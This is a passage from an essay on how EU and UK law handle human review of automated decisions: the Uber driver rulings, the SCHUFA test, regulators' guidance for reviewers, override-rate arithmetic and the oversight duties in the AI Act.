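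The other two judgments concerned drivers' requests to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated fraud probability scores. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, reports that the court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weights at an aggregated level, with enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola invoked trade secrecy, but the court held that this did not justify withholding everything. In October 2023 Uber faced a penalty of €584,000 for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

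Not every decision fell within Article 22. The court refused one driver's request and held that the right to information about a decision's logic covers only decisions within that article. If a human closed a driver's account after real consideration, the driver therefore has no right to learn how the software's alert worked, however much it influenced the human. The court admitted that the Dutch text could be read more broadly, but relied on the English and French versions. Metikoš thinks those versions are just as ambiguous and prefers a 2020 ruling in which the Austrian authority ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

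That criticism is fair as a policy argument. An algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human really makes, and the person affected needs to understand both the algorithm's part and the human's to contest it.

### Suspended before anyone looks

Uber later faced a much larger penalty over decisions in which, the regulator found, no human took part. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 over events between 2018 and 2022. The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights organisation, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the decisions covered as temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings.

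Uber has appealed. It said that suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review. Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber* reports that the company also denied ever automating permanent deactivations.

Even if Uber is right about permanent deactivations, the complaint about temporary ones remains unanswered. One fraud alert could lead to two decisions, a suspension now and a permanent closure later. Careful review before the closure does not prevent the driver from losing income during the suspension. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, on this timing: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

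In a pending collective claim, the Dutch foundation Stichting WIE International goes further, arguing in its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* that Uber breaches Article 22 whenever its system sets a driver's pay or allocates a ride. The foundation's economists estimate that 48% of drivers in their Dutch dataset now earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. If a court accepts that Article 22 applies to these decisions, Uber could hardly have a person review every ride offer, so the case may depend on whether automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers.

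### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU has since adopted more specific rules for platform work in Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. It also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

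Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took *or supported*. For serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.

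The words "or supported" entitle a driver to an explanation even after meaningful human review, when the Amsterdam court would have denied one. The driver does not have to prove anything about the reviewers first. The requirement that a human being take the decision is less clear. An automatic suspension plainly breaks it, but a platform could still say that two employees in a distant office made the decision. A platform that used reviewers without training or authority would breach the staffing requirements, but meeting those requirements does not prove that a trained reviewer looked at a particular file.

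Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. There seems to be no full count yet, but several started late. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reported in May that the German government was still drafting its law. O'Byrne's *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive* says that Ireland had begun work, while CMS's *From gig to guarantee* says that Hungary had not taken any steps. A worker generally can't enforce an untransposed directive against a private company, so a driver in a country without the new law still has to rely on the GDPR.

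### When the tests disagree

The bank example shows how the two tests can give different results. Suppose an outside agency supplies the scores, and the bank treats a low score as a serious warning that an applicant needs strong evidence to overcome. Its clerks read the payslips, phone the applicant and have full authority to lend. They still refuse 960 out of 1,000 applicants with low scores.

Under the SCHUFA test, the agency has probably made 960 automated decisions that ended in refusals, because the bank draws strongly on its scores. The bank's refusals are human decisions under the Amsterdam test, because the clerks competently assessed each case and could have decided otherwise. The two conclusions are compatible because the score and the refusal are separate acts. An applicant could require the agency to explain the score and have a person review it, but could not demand a fresh review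 from the bank under Article 22.

The results reverse if the bank feeds the agency's score into its own model, with very little weight among thirty other inputs, and the clerks confirm whatever the model recommends. The agency has then made no automated decision, because the bank does not draw strongly on its score, but the bank has made one, because its clerks contribute nothing.

Each test has a practical weakness. A credit agency can break the law because of how a bank uses its scores, even though the agency may be unable to observe that use. KSV1870's contract terms can move the cost of a breach to the customer, but they don't let the agency see what the customer's clerks do. The Amsterdam test puts responsibility on the company that employs the reviewers, but that company holds nearly all the evidence about them.

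The hardest case is a bank that calculates its own scores and employs the same careful clerks. The Court of Justice based its argument about a gap in legal protection on a situation with three parties, in which the lender could not explain the score. Because this bank can, a court might treat the score as mere preparation for the clerk's decision instead of extending the SCHUFA test. The applicant would then have no right under Article 22 to have the score reviewed and, on the Amsterdam court's narrow reading, no right to have its logic explained. An applicant with the same score who was refused by the first bank's equally careful clerks would have both rights against the agency.

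## What regulators now ask of a human reviewer

The Amsterdam judges examined the work of Uber's reviewers long after the drivers had lost their accounts. Regulators have since tried to describe a reviewer's job in advance, in enough detail for organisations to set it up properly. The most thorough attempt is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) released as a consultation draft in March and finalised in July.

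The authority wrote this tool mainly for the threshold, where a human takes part before a decision affects anyone, under both the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive. It considers the same points relevant to the remedy, though it didn't design the tool for that. It called the draft "not a checklist" because some of the questions won't fit some processes, and *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the final version as practical guidance. The tool isn't binding, so a bank doesn't break the law merely by departing from it. But the authority also enforces Article 22, so a bank whose clerks meet none of the criteria should expect it to object.

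### The four parts of the Dutch tool

Under the heading "human", the authority asks what a person can contribute that an algorithm can't. In one example, software flags a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment. A suspiciously large amount may contain a misplaced comma, and an empty address field may belong to someone whose address is protected. Reviewers need access to such information and the freedom to act on it. The authority warns that without that freedom, the decision could still count as solely automated.

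The authority also wants reviewers to use "discretion", and admits this is perhaps the hardest part to define. Suppose an interviewer thinks a job applicant lacks leadership qualities, but software that analysed the cover letter has scored the applicant 9. The interviewer may start to doubt a judgment they can't express as a number. To check whether reviewers still think for themselves, an organisation can have them decide some cases before they see the software's output, then compare their decisions with it.

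"Technology and design" covers what the reviewer sees and in what order. People tend to hold on to the first piece of information they get, so a clerk who first sees the label "potential fraudster" will read the rest of the file with that label in mind. If software sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to be investigated than someone from Zoetermeer. A reviewer can take a red risk score as a sign of guilt, and can learn little from a bare score of 0.5 unless the screen also shows what it is based on and how it compares with other scores. In the bank example, the simplest improvement would be to show the clerk the payslips first and the score last.

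To keep reviews from becoming routine, the authority suggests adding randomly chosen people to the list of those the algorithm selected, so that reviewers can't assume everyone on it deserves suspicion. It also suggests varying how the output appears, but cautions that this could change the decisions. That is a serious drawback, since two applicants with identical files should not get different decisions because their reviewers saw different screens.

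"Process" is largely about the reviewer's time and authority. The regulator sets no minimum time per case, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives a more concrete example of a reviewer who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day, and so must read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

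Reviewers also have to feel free to contradict the algorithm. The Dutch authority describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it concerns the wrong person, but has never learned how to correct the system. Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories, and the software recorded every change staff made. A trainer had warned staff that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves, and they rarely changed anything.

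The authority says organisations should not punish reviewers for honest mistakes but should still check the quality of their work. This is difficult because the record that lets a manager check quality is also what frightened the Polish staff. An organisation could reduce the problem by asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the algorithm as well as when they disagree, so that agreeing is no longer the easier option.

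Under "Governance", the organisation remains responsible. It should document how reviewers work, test the process with them before launch, and train them. After launch, it can feed misleading data or false outputs into the system to see whether reviewers notice, which the authority calls "mystery shopping". It can also count complaints and track the override rate, though the authority considers that rate only a starting point for further investigation.

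These conditions are much more useful to someone designing a process than the half-page test in the 2018 EU guidelines. They help a judge less, because the regulator doesn't say how many can fail before a decision becomes solely automated. If a clerk has plenty of time and full authority but a badly designed screen, for example, the tool gives no way to weigh the bad screen against the other two.

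### What respondents criticised and what changed

Several respondents asked about the document's legal status, according to the authority's summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). They also wanted definitions of the other terms in Article 22, such as "decision" and "significantly affects".

A more fundamental criticism was that human reviewers can take the blame for mistakes that began with other people's choices. Their presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone accountable. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) wanted intervention to be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable", but it is fair to hold reviewers accountable only for what they had the power to change.

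Respondents also raised selective automation bias, in which a reviewer follows the algorithm for one group of people and uses their own judgment for another. Some thought an algorithm should never give the reviewer a finished decision. Others argued that meaningful intervention is impossible when nobody can explain the algorithm in terms people understand, much as Privacy International had suggested in 2017.

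The final version, published on 23 July 2025, kept the four parts. It appears to add a requirement that reviewers have enough "AI literacy", according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The draft did not use this AI Act term, which respondents had asked for. The change is probably modest, since in the draft the authority already expected reviewers to understand the algorithm and asked whether they knew basic statistics. The authority left "decision" and "significantly affects" for later guidance.

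The authority has since partly answered the objection about unexplainable models. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* reports that, in a later draft on the right to an explanation, the authority said nobody can currently explain models such as large neural networks adequately. The authority concluded that organisations using them are unlikely to meet their duties to the people affected. A bank that can't explain a score to the applicant presumably can't explain it to the clerk either. The clerk could still make a real decision by assessing the whole file afresh, as the authority recognised in its March draft, but then the model saves the bank little or no work.

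### Choosing which tax returns to check

The Dutch tax office uses software to select returns for a manual check, and the responsible minister asked whether this needed a specific law. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) advised in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) that no specific law was needed, provided that any significant effects follow only after a meaningful human review. The tax office must also investigate and prevent discrimination. The advice interprets the law but doesn't bind a court, and the authority had not investigated what the tax office did in practice.

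The reasoning runs as follows:

- **Selecting a return is a decision based on profiling.** This is true even if the software flags only 1% of returns, because it has also profiled the other 99% and put them in the low-risk group.
- **The flag does not normally have a significant effect.** It doesn't change what the taxpayer owes. Nor does the extra trouble of a light, routine check usually count, or a higher chance that the office will find a genuine error.
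- **If an official then checks the return properly, a human has taken part.** The resulting tax bill is not solely automated. The official has to know how the selection works and how it influences the final decision.
- **If the software does not flag the return, the computer sets the tax.** That decision is solely automated and has legal effects. But the authority considers the calculation separate from the profiling, and Dutch law lets public bodies automate decisions that do not rest on profiling if suitable safeguards exist. The authority found those safeguards in general administrative law.

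The flag itself can still cause harm, for instance if the office automatically stores it or shares it with other agencies. In *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the authority gave the example of chronically ill or disabled people with low incomes and high deductions for care costs, whom a selection rule might flag repeatedly. Careful review by an official doesn't solve this problem, because the repeated checks are themselves the burden.

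The advice is compatible with the SCHUFA judgment as long as officials use a flag only to decide which deductions to check. If they rejected almost every deduction that the software flagged, the flag would begin to resemble a credit score on which a bank "draws strongly". Compatibility therefore depends largely on the quality of the manual check.

When the authority asked for details in March 2025, the office had more than 100 selection instruments in use, the oldest from the mid-1990s. It reported human intervention for over three quarters of them and none for almost 15%, and it did not know about a few. An instrument without a human reviewer may be lawful if it has no significant effects, but the office had little basis for judging this because it had carried out a data protection impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the instruments. The authority also told the office to establish whether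 the human intervention it reported was meaningful. Citing its own final tool, the authority warned that time pressure or an unclear system could make a reviewed decision count as solely automated.

The authority's covering letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), asked for a plan by 1 December 2025. In *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), seven years after the GDPR began to apply, the Dutch finance ministry acknowledged the authority's finding that the available information did not show whether the office complied with Article 22.

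### Twelve assumptions about human oversight

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a technical briefing in its TechDispatch series on why human oversight so often fails. The briefing describes twelve flawed assumptions about the technology, the people and how they interact. The EDPS states that the briefing offers no legal interpretation.

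Some of the assumptions concern the reviewer's power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices, but management wanted volume and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

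Organisations may also assume that the system will hand over difficult cases to the reviewer, but it will do so only if someone has designed it to recognise them. They may expect explanations to help the reviewer, but a clear explanation of a wrong output can make the output more convincing. And they may rely on the reviewer to make up for a poor system. The EDPS points out that this can fail even when the reviewer is right. If software wrongly picks out a person for arrest, a human assessment may lead to their release, but only after the police have arrested them.

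The EDPS defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. It defines "effective" oversight as having a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for example by preventing harm or making decisions fairer. These definitions overlap too much, because better decisions usually mean better outcomes. The distinction works better if "meaningful" describes the reviewer's position and conduct, while "effective" describes the results. Under that reading, a clerk who carefully reads every file and has full authority to disagree has intervened meaningfully even if the system made no mistakes to correct.

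In the briefing, the EDPS proposes a "presumption of automation by default" for decision-support systems whose recommendations people rely on heavily. Under this presumption, the organisation should treat the system as if it operated alone and apply effective human oversight. One of the EDPS's examples of such reliance is a police risk tool in Durham, England.

This presumption would not bring the decisions under Article 22, and the EDPS expressly avoids calling recommendation systems automated decision-making systems. An organisation that adopts the presumption would design its safeguards as if the human reviewer added nothing. That is a sensible starting point, but the EDPS does not define heavy reliance, and organisations whose reviewers defer to the system may be the least likely to notice it.

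### From assumptions to controls

In May 2026 the EDPS turned this analysis into EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. EU institutions can use it to assess their own oversight, but the EDPS did not design it as a formal compliance test, and it does not determine when the law requires a human. A private bank could borrow from it voluntarily. The main controls are fairly specific:

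- **A second reviewer.** More than one person independently checks decisions with legal effects or a high impact, such as disciplinary proceedings. The word "independently" matters. Uber said that two employees had to agree before it closed an account, but a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may simply follow it. The 2025 briefing describes a parallel version that avoids this, in which neither reviewer knows what the other decided.
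- **Authority to stop the system.** A reviewer can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. If the bank's clerk discovers that the software counts repaid debts as unpaid, overriding one score helps one applicant, whereas stopping the system protects the rest.
- **Workload limits.** Reviewers have a maximum quota per shift and no other tasks during reviews, with breaks after demanding decisions.
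- **Sampling.** Auditors examine a defined share of past decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes, so that wrong approvals come to light too.
- **Metrics and tests.** The organisation records and analyses every override and regularly inserts artificial anomalies to see how quickly and accurately reviewers respond. Airport security already does something similar by adding fictional threats to X-ray images of luggage.

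Reviewing a sample of automated decisions does not make them human decisions. As the EDPS noted in 2025, the review happens after the decisions are made, so the people concerned may already have been harmed, and those outside the sample get no review.

Like most checklists, this one can also be satisfied without ensuring meaningful review. The bank could tick the box for a maximum quota by setting it at 200 files a day.

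### What an override rate can't show

Both regulators recommend counting overrides. The count does not show whether the reviewer changed the right outputs, although it is easy to collect and looks like a direct measure of human influence.

Suppose a tool gives yes-or-no answers in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewer A changes 50 answers, of which 45 were wrong. Reviewer B changes 50 at random, of which 5 were wrong on average. With only two possible answers, changing a wrong one corrects it and changing a right one creates a new error.

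| | Outputs changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 60 |
| Reviewer B | 50 | 5 | 45 | 140 |

Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%. A removes 40% of the errors, while B leaves the organisation worse off than if it had employed nobody. More generally, if the tool makes *E* errors and a reviewer changes *n* outputs, of which *c* were wrong, the number of errors left is *E* − *c* + (*n* − *c*), or *E* + *n* − 2*c*. The reviewer therefore reduces errors only if more than half of their changes are correct. (This treats all errors as equally serious. In practice a wrongful refusal and a wrongful approval may have very different costs.)

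The overall figures can also hide selective automation bias. Suppose 50 of the tool's errors concern men and 50 concern women, and A corrects 40 of the errors about men and 5 of those about women. A would still have the better record, but the women would have gained very little from the review.

A review's accuracy also does not settle whether it is legally meaningful. B changed 50 outcomes but would fail the test in the 2018 guidelines, because B chose at random without assessing the files. A could pass that test despite missing 55 errors. A conscientious reviewer with poor judgment might even satisfy the law while making the decisions worse.

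The organisation can tell A from B only if it knows which outputs were wrong, and often it can't find out. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. The best argument for planting test errors is that the bank knows the right answers in advance. If it planted 20 errors that were as hard to spot as real ones, A would catch about nine and B about one. It would also need test cases with correct outputs, since a reviewer who changed everything would catch all 20. Realistic errors are still difficult to create. Reviewers may easily spot an income with an extra zero and still miss the subtler mistakes the model makes.

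A very high override rate may indicate a problem with the system itself. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent intervention to avoid harmful results is unsuitable for use until the organisation has fixed it.

### The UK's statutory test

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules have applied fully since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, as Erskine-Fox (2026) notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They cover ordinary organisations through Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, and the police and other law enforcement bodies through sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*.

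The law doesn't define "meaningful", but section 50A requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is in line with the SCHUFA judgment, since a human who relies mostly on a profile contributes less. Parliament did not say how much profiling is too much. Under section 50D, ministers can decide by regulations, which Parliament must approve, whether human review counts as meaningful in particular kinds of case. This could give organisations certainty, but if ministers declared a weak form of review meaningful, a person affected by it would find it much harder to argue otherwise.

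UK police may now take significant decisions solely by automated means if the decisions do not use sensitive data. If sensitive data is used, the police need the person's explicit consent or a law that requires or authorises the decision. In either case, the police must normally inform the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request.

An exception applies where these steps would, for example, prejudice a criminal investigation. The police must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement, without being asked. Like a remedy, this review comes after the decision, but it protects people who do not know they need a remedy and so cannot check whether the review was genuine.

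The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) described the general change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*, 2026). A British bank therefore risks less than a German or Dutch one by admitting that its software makes the decisions. It must still provide the safeguards, so the test for meaningful human intervention still matters to applicants.

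The ICO sets out its own interpretation in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft it opened for consultation on 31 March 2026. The draft covers the general rules, not those for the police, and will inform a later statutory code of practice. The law firm commentary in Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that employers must ensure human involvement is active and genuine. The reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. This is close to the EU guidelines of 2018, so the two systems still agree on what a reviewer should do, though they now attach different consequences to a failure.

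Practice seems to lag behind in Britain as well. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) cited evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. It had also spoken to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* (2026).

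## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Employers and banks often buy the software their reviewers use. If that software doesn't show the reasons for a score or doesn't allow reviewers to change it, even a conscientious reviewer can do little. The GDPR generally puts no duties on the company that designed the software, but the EU's AI Act does. The Act calls that company the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". Both have human oversight duties if the system is "high-risk", but these duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

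A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III. *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, so the bank's scoring software from the earlier example is high-risk.

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends on the provider's intended purpose, and advertising counts as evidence of that purpose. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't exclude high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that wasn't classified as high-risk. For example, a probation service could take on these duties if it used a general chatbot to estimate whether offenders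 would reoffend.

Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply if the bank's clerk really makes the decision, but under the AI Act the scoring software is high-risk whatever the clerk does. According to LexBlog, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category under the draft guidelines just by insisting that a person takes part.

The Act is also narrower than the GDPR because it covers only AI, which roughly means software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A program that applies fixed rules written by officials may fall outside the Act, even if Article 22 GDPR covers its decisions.

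### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 14* (online edition, updated to July 2026) requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

Under paragraph 2, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and data quality. Oversight is therefore a last layer of protection, and a provider shouldn't rely on it to make up for a poor model.

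The same paragraph covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which could include clerks who confirm every score. If the instructions tell clerks to assess every file, a clerk who confirms scores without doing so is misusing the system, and any provider could foresee this. On that reading, the provider has to design the system to guard against it. No court can test this argument until the duties apply.

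Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, for example by showing the payslips on screen before the score. It can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second review of large loans. A system may need one or both kinds.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do:

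- Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. The bank's clerk might need to know that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants.
- Remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system makes recommendations to a human decision-maker. This puts the 1992 worry about deferring to computers into a binding law, but awareness is a modest goal. A clerk can know about automation bias and still show it.
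- Interpret the output correctly. A clerk who sees a score of 0.5 has to know what it measures.
- Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in its operation or stop it safely. This is easy to picture with a machine on a factory floor. At the bank, a stop button is of little use unless the clerks have another way to process applications, since otherwise nobody will dare to press it.

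The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify the whole list, and the list does not require a human to look at each output. Depending on the risks, a bank might comply with Article 14 even if the software refused applicants directly while one employee watched a dashboard for unusual patterns. The refusals would still be solely automated decisions under the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves intact.

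Compliance with Article 14 does not prove that a human made the decision. A bank could show a court its override button and well-designed screen, but the court could not tell from these whether the clerk had read the applicant's file.

### The deployer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Under the 2018 EU guidelines, reviewers were already expected to have authority and competence, but the guidelines were not legally binding. "Support" could include enough time to review each file, although the article does not specify this.

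Deployers also have to follow the provider's instructions. If the instructions limited a clerk to reviewing 40 files a day, a bank that set a quota of 200 would probably break the law. But a provider that sells its software by promising faster decisions has little reason to include such a limit. Without one, the bank has a lot of freedom, because Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff when they carry out the provider's oversight measures.

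The bank must monitor how the system works. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when clerks follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If the logs record when clerks opened files and changed scores, they would be the kind of evidence Uber could have used in Amsterdam.

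Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system listed in Annex III, even if it only assists in a decision about them. This partly solves the detection problem under Article 22, because the applicant would learn that software played a part and might then ask what the clerk did. For police systems, the information rules of the Law Enforcement Directive apply instead.

The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty that applies to all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they only have to take measures to support its development, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The training requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems did not change.

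### A right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, except one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

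The decision does not have to be solely automated. That would help drivers like those who lost in Amsterdam, since Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers or inform decisions to end their contracts. The Amsterdam court held that the GDPR gives no right to learn the logic behind a decision that a human really made. It would also help bank applicants who may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR because the bank calculates its own scores and employs careful clerks.

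The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, its practical effect may be small because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. This is true of fully automated refusals, but the GDPR right does not cover decisions that a human really makes, which are where people most need the new right.

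It is less clear how much detail the deployer must give. Explaining "the role of the AI system" might mean giving the weight of each factor in the applicant's score, or only saying that the clerk considered a score. The shorter explanation would be of little use to someone trying to show that a repaid debt had counted against them. Even a full explanation does not entitle the person to a new decision.

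| | Article 14 AI Act | Article 22 GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | The provider, with related duties for the deployer in Article 26 | The organisation that makes the decision |
| When it applies | When a system has a high-risk purpose, even if a human makes every decision | When a decision is solely automated and has legal or similarly significant effects |
| Start date | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, 2 August 2028 for regulated products | 25 May 2018 |
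| What the affected person can demand | Nothing under Article 14 itself, but Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of some decisions | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest a permitted decision |

Someone who suspects a breach of Article 14 can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems. The authority might make the provider fix the screen, but it would not reconsider the applicant's loan.

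### Police and court systems

Annex III lists five uses by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, as long as the assessment does not rest solely on profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour
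- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime

The list has separate entries for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage, and for systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Being listed does not make a use lawful. The French law of 1978 barred judges from basing a decision on a personality profile at all, and the AI Act does not override such national rules.

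The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples of high-risk tools, including one that assesses the danger to a victim of domestic violence and one that scores young suspects in police detention on their risk of reoffending. Tools that inform parole decisions or that criminal courts use to estimate reoffending are also high-risk. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is not high-risk, because it does not assess individuals. People in a neighbourhood that the software flags may still encounter the police more often, but Article 14 does not protect them.

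### The exemption for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from being classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a human has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment.

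A system that profiles people can never use the exemption, so most individual risk scores stay in the high-risk category. The Commission explicitly says this about domestic violence tools and courts' reoffending tools. The exemption does cover software that checks whether a probation officer has completed every field in a form.

The Commission's other probation example is more doubtful. It would exempt a system that collects and pre-sorts convictions, probation reports and other records for a human officer. The Dutch data protection authority has warned that people hold on to the first piece of information they see. If the software puts a violent offence from ten years ago at the top and a good recent report at the bottom, it might influence the officer almost as much as a score would. If it did, the provider could not honestly say that the system had no material influence.

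The provider makes this assessment itself and must document its reasons before selling the system. Authorities can ask to see them. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, although the omnibus shortened the entry.

### Predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans some predictions however good the human oversight is. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of their personality traits. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the postponement did not affect it. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

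Here "solely" concerns the evidence, whereas in Article 22 of the GDPR it concerns the human's part in the decision. A prediction rests solely on profiling if no facts connect the person to a crime. Suppose software predicts from a man's age, address and friends that he will commit a burglary, and a police officer reviews the prediction for an hour. The review might satisfy Article 22, but the prediction would still be illegal.

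The Commission's examples leave the ban fairly narrow. The Commission treats the reoffending score for detained young suspects as lawful under Article 5(1)(d) because the police calculate it after detention, when verifiable facts already link the suspect to a crime. It adds that the authorities consider the score alongside other information and make the final decision themselves.

This is hard to accept without qualification. Detention shows that the police suspect someone, and the suspicion may be wrong. Facts about one alleged theft are also weak evidence of whether a teenager will offend again, so most of the prediction could still come from the profile. If any detention were enough to avoid the ban, the ban would mainly protect people the police had not yet detained. A better test would be whether the facts contribute substantially to the prediction.

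### Two people to confirm a face

Article 14(5) contains the Act's most concrete rule on oversight. A deployer may not act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one checks, such as comparing a traveller's face with their passport photo.

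The word "separately" matters because two officers catch more false matches when they judge independently. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches. If their judgments are independent, both will wrongly confirm only about 4 of the 100. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, both will wrongly confirm 20. The article does not expressly require the deployer to hide the first answer from the second officer, but the rule achieves much less without that precaution.

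A second check also increases the number of correct matches that are rejected. If each officer wrongly rejects 10 out of 100 correct matches, two officers checking independently will together reject 19. That might be acceptable before an arrest, but less so in the search for a missing child.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This exception needs a basis in law, so a police force can't grant it to itself. But police and border authorities are among the main users of these systems, so national legislatures could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

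Police whom this exception frees from the two-person check still have to comply with Article 26(10) when they search recorded material for a suspect or a convicted person. They need authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If authorisation is refused, they must stop the search and delete the data linked to it. They don't need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of verifiable facts linked to the offence. This exemption probably covers comparing a still from a shop's camera with police photographs.

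Police also may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. This keeps at least one person involved, but Article 26 does not specify how carefully that person has to compare the faces.

### Enabling oversight without requiring a result

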